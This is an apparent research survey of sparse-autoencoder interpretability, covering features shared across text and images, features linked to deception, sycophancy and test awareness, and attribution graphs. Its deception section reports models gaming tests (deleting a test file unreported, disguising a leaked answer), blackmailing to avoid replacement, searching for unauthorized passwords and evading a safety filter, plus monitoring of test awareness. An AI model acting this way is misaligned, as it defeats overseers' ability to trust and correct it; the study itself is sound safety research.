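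Anthropic has also found an eye feature in Claude that fires on faces drawn with keyboard characters, on SVG code (instructions for drawing a picture) and on prose in several languages, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Visual Features Across Modalities*. The feature is abstract, but all of these inputs are text, so they don't show that it also fires on photographs.

### How many features do text and images share?

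Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, studied layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They took the first 5,000 of about 131,000 features in a dictionary. For each feature, another model wrote one description from the five images that activated it most and another from the five texts that activated it most. A feature counted as shared if its two descriptions scored above 0.8 on each of two separate similarity measures.

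By this rule, 2,291 features were textual, 470 visual and only 132 shared, or about 5% of the classifiable features. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 249 features in this comparison, 223 passed at 0.7 but only 23 at 0.9. The model that wrote the descriptions was also given the accompanying text when it described images and the accompanying image when it described text, which may have made the two descriptions more alike.

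Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found far more shared features in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They trained SAEs on image and text tokens together and had language models describe what each feature responds to in each medium, then judge whether the two descriptions match. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

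| Layer | Features with a description in both media | Share of these whose descriptions match | Matching features as a share of all described features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% |

Most features that fire on both text and images therefore don't seem to mean the same thing in both. One feature, from a modified SAE in the same study, fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Another fires on city skylines and on descriptions of Pomeranian dogs. Counting every feature that ever fires on both would greatly overstate how much the model shares between text and images.

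Even the 20% to 25% may be too high, because Liao and colleagues counted any match that the judging model scored above zero. This looser rule probably explains part of the difference from the 5% in LLaVA-NeXT, though the models, layers and dictionaries differ too.

Even in the same model, the measured share of matching features depends on how the SAE is trained. The modified SAE has an extra penalty that encourages each feature to cover one coherent region of an image. Among features with both text and image descriptions, it raised the share whose descriptions matched by 1 to 4 percentage points. But fewer features had both descriptions, so matching features fell from 25% to 18% of all described features at layer 10, and also fell at layers 15 and 20.

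*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports a similar effect in CLIP and three other models that encode a whole image or text as a single vector. Ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate features for images and text, even when the two had the same meaning. An SAE that picks its features one after another learned many more that respond to both.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% of features in LLaVA 1.5 that were most active for images of a kind of object with the 1% most active for text about it. The two sets overlapped for most kinds of object examined, but the paper describes this result as preliminary and qualitative.

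### Where sharing appears, and whether the model uses it

Venhoff and colleagues froze CLIP and Gemma 2 and trained only the projector, so Gemma could not adapt to images. They then applied SAEs that Google had trained on Gemma's text activations. In early layers, these SAEs reconstructed the image tokens poorly and activated too many features. Around layer 18 of 26, the error and the number of active features fell, and the labels of the strongest features began to match what the image showed.

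*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also found the largest mismatch in early layers. It took an SAE trained on a text model and continued training it on a version of the model that accepts images. Training on image tokens moved the features further from their original directions than training on text tokens did, mainly in the early layers.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) had people examine a small random sample of features from five layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. The raters described each feature's images and texts separately, then decided whether the descriptions matched. Later layers had more shared features. Liao and colleagues saw no such rise in Qwen2.5-VL, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

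A feature that appears in late image tokens may have little effect on the answer. Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence. A coherent description can still be wrong, so this test alone doesn't prove that the model had stopped using the image tokens. But steering the image tokens also had less effect in deeper layers. The researchers think the model has by then copied the information it needs from the image into the text tokens.

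Rajaram and colleagues also tried to steer the image tokens with directions taken from text, for example to make the model describe one kind of object as another. These directions worked no better than random ones, while directions taken from images worked well. Steering with one feature from their SAEs, which they had trained on both text and images, made the model add a moat full of water to its description of a cannon on dry land. They suggest that text directions fail because they match image tokens only in later layers, where the model no longer relies on those tokens. If so, a rising count of shared features in late layers would be weak evidence about how the model understands images.

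Lanza and colleagues steered three features, one textual, one visual and one shared, while LLaVA-NeXT told a story. Steering the shared feature seemed to change the story most, but they tested only one feature of each type, so the difference could easily come from the particular features rather than their type.

### Two sizes of Gemma 2

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the frozen-model experiment with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Both Gemma models had text-trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features. With ordinary projector training, image tokens came to resemble text in the last layers of both Gemma models, but never did in Llama. Size can't explain this difference, since Llama is nearly as large as the bigger Gemma. The cause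 might be the model family or the different training method used for the Llama dictionaries.

Kravets and colleagues then added a term to the projector's training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \text{average of } \|\mathbf{x}_l-\mathbf{r}_l\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_l$ is an image token's activation at layer $l$, $\mathbf{r}_l$ is the text SAE's reconstruction of it, and the average runs over the image tokens in the first five layers. The projector now has to produce image tokens that text features can rebuild. In all three models, image tokens resembled text from the first layer on. In one test of this method, 63% of images had a fitting label on at least one of their three strongest features. The rate was 58% for sketches, paintings and clip art.

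A steering experiment tested whether the features affect what the model describes. It altered only the patches that showed a chosen object, for instance by subtracting the text direction for "cat" or adding the one for "dog". A language model scored each description 2 if it changed as intended and the rest stayed accurate, 1 if it changed but included invented details, and 0 if the steering failed. The table shows the average score over 100 images for three image encoders.

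| Encoder and projector training | Remove object, 2 billion | Remove object, 9 billion | Replace object, 2 billion | Replace object, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ordinary | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, ordinary | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| I-JEPA, ordinary | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2, extra term | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| CLIP, extra term | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
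| I-JEPA, extra term | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

With ordinary training, steering with text directions never worked better in the larger model and usually worked worse. This doesn't show that larger models share fewer features between text and images, because Kravets and colleagues steered the first three layers, where image tokens don't yet resemble text in either model. They also used the same steering strength for both models, which may be weaker relative to the larger model's activations.

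With DINOv2, the extra term makes text directions work far better, but they work about equally well in the larger and smaller Gemma models. With CLIP, the score for replacing objects rises with model size, perhaps because the features also fire in the right part of the image more often, 64% of the time in the larger model and 20% in the smaller. These scores show that a projector can learn to express images in text features, but not that a model does so without being trained to. Because both Gemma models stayed frozen, the experiment also can't show whether larger models learn to share more features when they are themselves trained on images.

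### A test that could settle the question

No study found as of late 2026 compares image-trained models of different sizes using matched SAEs. McDougall and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma 3 provide much of what such a study would need. Only the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters accept images, but all three use the same image encoder, so the larger models would not benefit from a better encoder. To include smaller models, researchers could attach that encoder to frozen copies of all five sizes. Comparing the frozen copies with the normal models would also show how much of the feature sharing comes from training on images.

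The dictionaries should match across models in size, L0, relative depth and amount of training, and researchers should report reconstruction error separately for image and text tokens. They would need to train one set of dictionaries on text and another on a fixed mixture of text and images. The text dictionaries test whether images activate features that the model uses for language, while the mixed ones can also find features that text alone would miss. Repeating the test with a second dictionary size and several random seeds would show whether a trend depends on those choices.

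The inputs could be several photographs and several written descriptions of each of a few hundred things. The photographs should contain no lettering, so that a model can't read the name of the thing. Every model should also be able to recognize each thing in both forms. Otherwise, an increase in shared features might only mean that larger models are better at identifying what is in a picture.

An image has hundreds of tokens and a short description perhaps twenty, so the photograph would activate far more features, which by itself would keep the overlap low. Keeping the same number of strongest features for each input would avoid this. The researchers could then compare sharing across media with sharing between two descriptions:

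$$\frac{J(\text{photo, its description})-J(\text{photo, unrelated description})}{J(\text{two descriptions of one thing})-J(\text{two unrelated descriptions})}$$

If the four overlaps were 0.20, 0.14, 0.50 and 0.20, the result would be (0.20 − 0.14)/(0.50 − 0.20), or 0.2. Unrelated pairs should include near misses, such as a photograph of a red apple with a description of a red car, to catch features that respond only to color or setting.

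In a causal test, researchers would first find the layers where removing the image tokens still makes answers wrong. At those layers, they would replace the "cat" feature with the "dog" feature on the relevant image patches, using features identified from text alone, and check how this affects the named animal and the rest of the description. They would scale the change to the typical length of each model's activations and compare its effect with that of random features of equal strength. If larger models share more features between text and images, both the overlap ratio and the success of these replacements should rise from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

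## What do features for deception and sycophancy detect?

A deception feature is harder to check than a feature for dogs in pictures, because the same sentence can be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a play. Researchers have found features in several large models whose labels suggest deception, but we can't tell from a label like "secrecy" whether the feature fires because the model is hiding something or because the text is about secrets.

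### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries for features related to deception, power-seeking and flattery.

| Feature | Texts that activate it most | Steering example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Covert operations, anonymous gifts, secret court orders | At five times its maximum, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user |
| Treacherous turns | A company that drops its promises after a takeover, a prosecutor who breaks a deal after a confession | None shown |
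| Biding time | Characters waiting years for revenge, an army still too weak to fight | None shown |
| Influence and manipulation | Advice on winning over a boss or getting into people's heads | None shown |
| Sycophantic praise | Characters flattering emperors and masters | At five times its maximum, Claude called a user an unmatched genius |

In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" means that an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. None of the texts shown for the "treacherous turn" feature involves an AI.

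The user in the last row claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Claude replied that the saying was old. The texts that activate this feature contain lavish compliments, so the feature may detect flattering language. A model can also be sycophantic by quietly agreeing with a user's mistake, and these examples don't show whether the feature would activate in that case.

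As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, these steering strengths are far above normal activation levels. Holding a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum activation made Claude write a scam that it would otherwise have refused.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this while the word is still in its input, but Claude, without steering, said it had. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Someone watching only features labeled "deception" could have missed the dilemma feature that was active before the untrue answer.

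Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of these features, since any model trained on stories will have been trained on examples of betrayal and flattery. When they asked Claude how it was doing, one of the features that fired was for AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. They point out that Claude might use such a feature to explain that it is trained to be harmless. They think studying when these features fire is more informative than showing that they exist.

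### Four readings of a deception feature

A feature labeled "deception" could detect the topic of deception, another person's deception, a role the model is playing, or the model's own intent to mislead.

If a deception feature detects the topic of deception, it should fire on an essay about lying even if nobody in it lies. If it detects other people's deception, it should fire on a character's statement when the story shows that it is a lie, but not when the story shows that the same statement is true. If it detects a role, it should fire when a user asks the model to speak as a liar, but not when the model only reads the liar's lines. If it detects the model's own deception, it should fire when the model gives a sincere user an answer that the model represents as false, but not when the model gives the same answer by mistake.

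In an invented story, Mara tells her brother that she has posted his letter, but it is still in her coat. In a comparison case, a coding assistant runs ten tests, sees two fail, and answers "All ten passed" when the user asks how they went. A researcher could check whether the model represents this answer as false by copying the conversation up to that point and asking the model to list the failed tests. If it names both, it had the information.

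| Text | Topic | Another's deception | Role | Own deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay about why people lie | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The model reads Mara's story | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The model plays Mara at a user's request | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| "All ten passed", after seeing two failures | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| "All ten passed", after a faulty log hid the failures | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

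The last two rows matter most for safety because both contain the same false answer. A real feature might fire in the first four rows, which would make it a poor alarm. But Templeton and colleagues see an advantage in that breadth, because an SAE trained on discussions of deception might then detect actual deception.

Even a feature that fires only in the fourth row might respond to any knowingly false statement, whatever its purpose. To test for intent to mislead, the researcher could tell the model that the user has already seen the log. The answer would still be false, but it could no longer mislead the user, so a feature for that intent should fire less strongly. Lowering the feature in the original conversation should also make the model report the two failures, without affecting its ability to explain what Mara did.

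The faults described earlier also apply to these features. Absorption could stop a deception feature from activating on a particular kind of lie, and a feature that activates on a lie in English may miss the same lie in Serbian.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Some of the best evidence that SAE features can explain bad behavior comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers each, in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. The version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

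They used an SAE with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They used 44 questions chosen to draw out bad behavior to measure which features became stronger after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of the 1,000 features that strengthened most and kept the ten that controlled the misalignment best.

The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Increasing the feature's activation made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and decreasing it in the misaligned versions made them less misaligned. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

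These results fit the role reading best. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. Some reasoning models that they rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without making the answers less accurate, so the feature does not simply detect lies. Raising a different feature, for sarcasm and satire, did produce false answers.

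The toxic persona feature still gave an early warning of misalignment. It was clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests.

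Wang and colleagues describe this as a fairly easy case because they already knew what the bad behavior was, another model could recognize it, and they could compare the model before and after a short period of training. They also tried ranking features by how much their activations rose on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to identify those four as the important ones.

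### Features for recognizing a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only during tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes an attempt to measure this. The researchers used ten SAE features and four contrastive vectors, which are directions found by subtracting the model's activation on one prompt from its activation on a contrasting prompt. For example, one prompt said that the assistant was being tested, and the other said that it was having a conversation.

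The labels of the ten SAE features include "fake or suspicious content", "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God", but none simply means "this is a safety test". Four of the ten features became more active on misalignment tests during training. The model may be reusing general concepts of fiction and fakery, in which case these features would also fire on many texts unrelated to testing.

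The researchers steered against each direction and counted how often the model took a harmful action.

| Test | Called it a test, without steering | Harmful actions, without steering | Harmful actions, with steering | Harmful actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chances to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
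| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the first test, steering against ten random SAE features caused no harmful actions, so the increase wasn't simply damage from steering. But most of the test-related directions raised the rate to no more than 5%, and some had no effect. The SAE features and contrastive vectors might contain something about ethics as well as testing, which Anthropic considers unlikely but can't rule out. The results suggest that recognizing a test explains part but not all of the model's good behavior, since even with steering it misbehaved less than its predecessor.

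Anthropic's 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, relies mainly on other methods for this question, including an activation verbalizer, which turns an activation into a written description. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, usually without the model mentioning it, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions at the company. A contrastive vector for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the percentages depend a good deal on the method.

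Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview against three contrastive vectors related to testing and monitoring made it somewhat more likely to help with misuse but had little effect on deception. A June 2026 Anthropic system card reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

The Mythos Preview card also describes a case in which the SAE seems to have missed the model's awareness of a grader. The model was told to fix failing tests without modifying the test files, but it deleted one of them and didn't report it. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that the dictionary was too small to contain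 one.

### Features that fire while a model hides something

Anthropic also used SAE features for deception and cheating to scan transcripts during training, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card. Two episodes in the card are closer to deception by the model itself than anything shown for Claude 3 Sonnet.

In one, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and accidentally displayed the answer. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information fired once the answer appeared. When the model then submitted the leaked number with a deliberately widened margin of error, so that it wouldn't look suspiciously precise, features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired.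 The features distinguished the accident from the cover-up within one session. But the model was also writing about how precise it should appear, so some of these features could have been responding to that topic.

The other episode is better evidence against the topic reading. After a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, the model left a place for the setting and wrote a comment telling the user to add it. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations fired, although the comment mentioned none of these things. But according to the verbalizer, the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. An alarm based on these features would have detected the workaround, but it wouldn't have shown that the model intended to deceive.

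Both are single transcripts, so they don't tell us how often the same features fire during honest work.

Steering doesn't settle what such features mean either. In another session, the model was searching for passwords that nobody had given it. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search less, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature led to more bad behavior, while a larger increase led to less. Testing only one steering strength could therefore mislead researchers about what a feature does.

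### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied how representations of 171 emotions affect cheating, blackmail and flattery. For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. The researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They used the resulting vectors instead of SAE features.

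In one test, the model learns that another AI will replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. In seven coding tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly toward it. Some of the cheating transcripts showed no sign of desperation.

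Steering toward "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering against them made it harsher. Sycophancy may therefore depend partly on representations of warmth, which also affect ordinary kindness and are unlikely to be labeled as sycophancy.

The study also bears on whether a representation belongs to the model itself or to a character. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost perpendicular set for the other speaker's. The same two sets appeared when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the directions distinguish the current speaker from the other one but aren't specific to the assistant. If deception works similarly, a feature might separate the speaker's lies from the listener's and still fire equally on the assistant's own lie and on Mara's line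 when the assistant plays Mara.

They also trained a classifier to detect emotions that a speaker conceals. It chose correctly among 15 emotions 76% of the time on new dialogues of the same kind, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most contained little recognizable emotion, so the researchers doubted that it had found a real representation of hidden feelings. A detector for hidden intentions could likewise do well on its test set without detecting those intentions.

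*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the main emotion directions represent concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues had told the model not to name the emotion in its stories, but a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest still contains many words that often appear near "desperate". The paper repeated the method with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. These vectors could also identify unnamed emotions in stories on new topics. The original stories aren't public, so the paper tested the method but not Claude's own representations.

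The criticism weakens the evidence from stories the most. Static word vectors don't explain why steering changes the rate of blackmail. They also fit poorly with an experiment in which a user reports taking a painkiller. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and the other words stayed the same, the "terrified" direction became more active in Claude's later layers.

### Are such features clearer in larger models?

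Researchers found these features in large models, but none of these studies compares models of different sizes with matched dictionaries, so they can't show whether the features exist because the models are large. To show that, someone would have to find that smaller models of the same family lack the features or have less precise versions of them.

These discoveries come from large models partly because AI companies study the models they sell and have the money to train dictionaries with millions of features. A search of a small model using a dictionary of 16,384 features might find nothing for treacherous turns only because the concept is too rare for a dictionary of that size.

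Training can also strengthen such features without any change in model size, as it did with the shared language features in BLOOM. The test-related features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more active during training.

Some of the evidence doesn't require a very large model. Static word vectors, which have no layers, pass part of the emotion test. Emergent misalignment also occurs in models much smaller than GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent, though this doesn't establish whether those models have a toxic persona feature. *Gemotions* repeated the emotion study on Google's open Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, but one more large model can't establish a trend.

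Size could still matter for the model's own deception, because the model has to keep track of the truth while saying something else. Researchers could test this with the Gemma 3 dictionaries for chat models. They could write several hundred versions of the coding conversation, with and without the faulty log, and keep only those in which every model can name the failed tests after seeing them. They would supply the answer "All ten passed" so that every model processes the same words. For each size, they would use half of the conversations to choose the feature that best separates known falsehoods from mistakes, then measure how well it does on the other half. This would test whether a model knows that the answer is false, which is necessary for deception but does not prove it. If the smaller models lie often enough, researchers could then repeat the measurement with answers the models chose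 themselves.

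## Does a readable vocabulary make the computation readable?

If a deception feature fires while a model gives a false answer, that is evidence about what the model represents at that moment, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer or whether the feature contributed to it. To explain the computation, we also need to know how some representations produce others and, eventually, the output.

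Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas are active before it answers. The model might have worked out the state first or memorized the sentence, in which case the Texas features would be a side effect. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So it uses the state as an intermediate step, although features for Dallas also promote "Austin" directly. The researchers found these paths with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

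### How to build an attribution graph

Ordinary SAE features describe an activation, but they don't explain how an MLP turns its input into its output. A transcoder addresses this by predicting the MLP's output from its input. As in an SAE, each feature has encoder weights and a direction, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature drives a later one by comparing the earlier feature's direction with the later feature's encoder weights.

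The method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced uses a cross-layer transcoder, as in the comparison of languages in Haiku. Because its features also write to later layers, the output of the third MLP, for instance, is approximately

$$\mathbf{y}_3 \approx W_{1\to3}\,\mathbf{s}_1 + W_{2\to3}\,\mathbf{s}_2 + W_{3\to3}\,\mathbf{s}_3$$

where $\mathbf{s}_1$ lists the strengths of the first layer's features and $W_{1\to3}$ holds the directions they write to layer 3. This makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The drawback is that the model itself may really work through such a chain, and the shorter graph would hide it.

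Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLPs gives a replacement model built from features. Its errors add up from layer to layer. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The researchers used prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

To get an exact match, they limit the replacement to one prompt and make two corrections. First, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes". An error node can influence features, but it has no label and nothing leads into it, so a path can't be traced back past one. Second, they hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, at their values in the original model. The graph can then show information moving from one token to another, but not why the model moved it.

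With these parts fixed, the effect of feature $i$ on the input of feature $j$ is simply

$$s_i\,w_{ij}$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the combined weight of the direct routes between them. The total input of feature $j$ is the sum of these effects over everything that feeds into it. In an invented case, a feature that promotes "Austin" fires when its input exceeds 2. It gets 1.5 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming a capital and 0.3 from an error node, 3.0 in total. Without the Texas feature, the input would be 1.5 and the "Austin" feature would stay silent.

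Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. The researchers therefore remove the parts with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behavior. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and label the groups. To test the graph, they suppress or strengthen those groups in the original model and check whether it responds as predicted. This test is essential because the replacement can produce the same output as the model through a different computation.

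### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have much the same structure. Some features represent the operation (finding an opposite), others represent the operand (smallness), and both lead to features for largeness. Features that detect the language of the prompt, for example from an opening quotation mark in a French text, help determine whether the output is "large", "grand" or the Chinese word.

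If these really are separate parts, it should be possible to replace one and leave the others alone. The researchers tried this with each of the three:

| Part replaced | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Suppress the features for opposites and add features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Replace the features for small size with features for heat, taken from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
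| Language | Replace the features that detect one language with those for another | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The first two swaps are better evidence of shared computation than overlap is, because a feature taken from an English prompt had the right effect in a French or Chinese one and wasn't just active there.

Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers call multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs. The other 10 of those 20 were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence on the answer, though some may have fallen just below the cutoff. Counting active features gives twice as many shared features here as counting those that appear in all three graphs.

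To swap the operation, the researchers also had to set the synonym features to six times their strength in the English prompt, though the answer began to change at about four times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which supports the idea of a common mechanism. But if the features carried the whole operation, their normal strength should have been enough. Features outside the group or the reconstruction error probably carry part of it.

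### The step through attention

The original graphs don't explain the most interesting step, from "small" to "large". The features for opposites act mainly by changing which positions the model's attention heads (the units that make up an attention sublayer) take information from. The graphs omit this influence because the method fixes the attention patterns.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover it. A head gives every earlier token a score, and tokens with higher scores get more of its attention. If SAE features describe both the token that is looking and the token it might look at, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

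$$\text{score} = \sum_i\sum_j s_i\,t_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot M\mathbf{d}_j) + \text{terms for errors and constants}$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the attending token, $t_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on the other token, $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the features' directions, and $M$ is a matrix of the head's weights.

Results on the French prompt fill in much of the missing step. A small set of attention heads changed "small" to "large". Their scores depended on features for "opposite" on the last token and, to a lesser extent, features for adjectives on the word "petit". Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model stop answering "grand" and shift toward "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible".

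With this extension, researchers still have to look by hand for competition between tokens, because a head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of all the others. The extension also replaces transcoders with SAEs at every layer, so effects that pass through an MLP no longer add up in the simple way described above and may apply only to the prompt being studied. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a different extension, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, that adds attention nodes to the graph. This version is available for the open 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

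### How often does tracing succeed?

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgment of prompts they chose, and they call it hard to quantify. Their published examples all come from that quarter, and they estimate that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Attention accounts for many of the failures, at least in the original version. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it had attended to "B". Error nodes account for other failures. When someone disguised a request for harmful software with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had prompted the refusal. A graph also leaves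 out inactive features, although an answer can depend on one feature having suppressed another.

Feature splitting also makes the computation harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A mechanism that looks like one step to a person can therefore involve different features on every prompt, so it is hard to tell whether the model is doing the same thing each time.

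They also checked how well the graphs predict what happens in the 18-layer model when someone removes a feature. The predicted and actual effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72, so the graphs are a useful guide. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original shift in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences build up over later layers and the match becomes much worse. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better.

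### What other groups found

Researchers at several organizations have rebuilt the method for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and two other groups report that these versions reproduce many of the original findings. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, for example, a prompt about Dallas activates Texas features and then features that promote "Austin", alongside shortcuts, much as it does in Haiku. The researchers also find that error nodes often block the important paths.

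A more basic problem is that each graph explains only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without revealing the model's general method for adding two numbers. Earlier research found signs that models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by something like rotation, but attribution graphs of addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. The joint report suggests that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into pieces. If so, researchers could give every piece a sensible label and still miss the structure that explains them all.

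Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. To complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to choose a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt. Some of the about 590,000 features in Goodfire's transcoder clearly relate to the task. One fires just before the larger date in a series, even when the date is in Roman numerals.

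Yet its effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14. A third kind responded to whether the year was odd or even, which has no obvious use in this task. Together these features may implement the known mechanism, but someone with only the graph could easily have described a different one. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which probably favored ones suited to years near 11.

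### Defining features by what they do

Labels based on the texts that activate a feature describe its causes better than its effects. Two recent lines of work start from the effects.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) infer a feature's role from the model's weights, without running the model on any text. They calculate which words would switch the feature on, which words it would promote in the output, and how it would affect attention in the next layer. They call a feature "semantic" if the ten words it promotes most are similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its influence is concentrated on a few words. Removing such features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B typically changed the top word's score by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing comparison features of similar strength changed it by at most 0.13.

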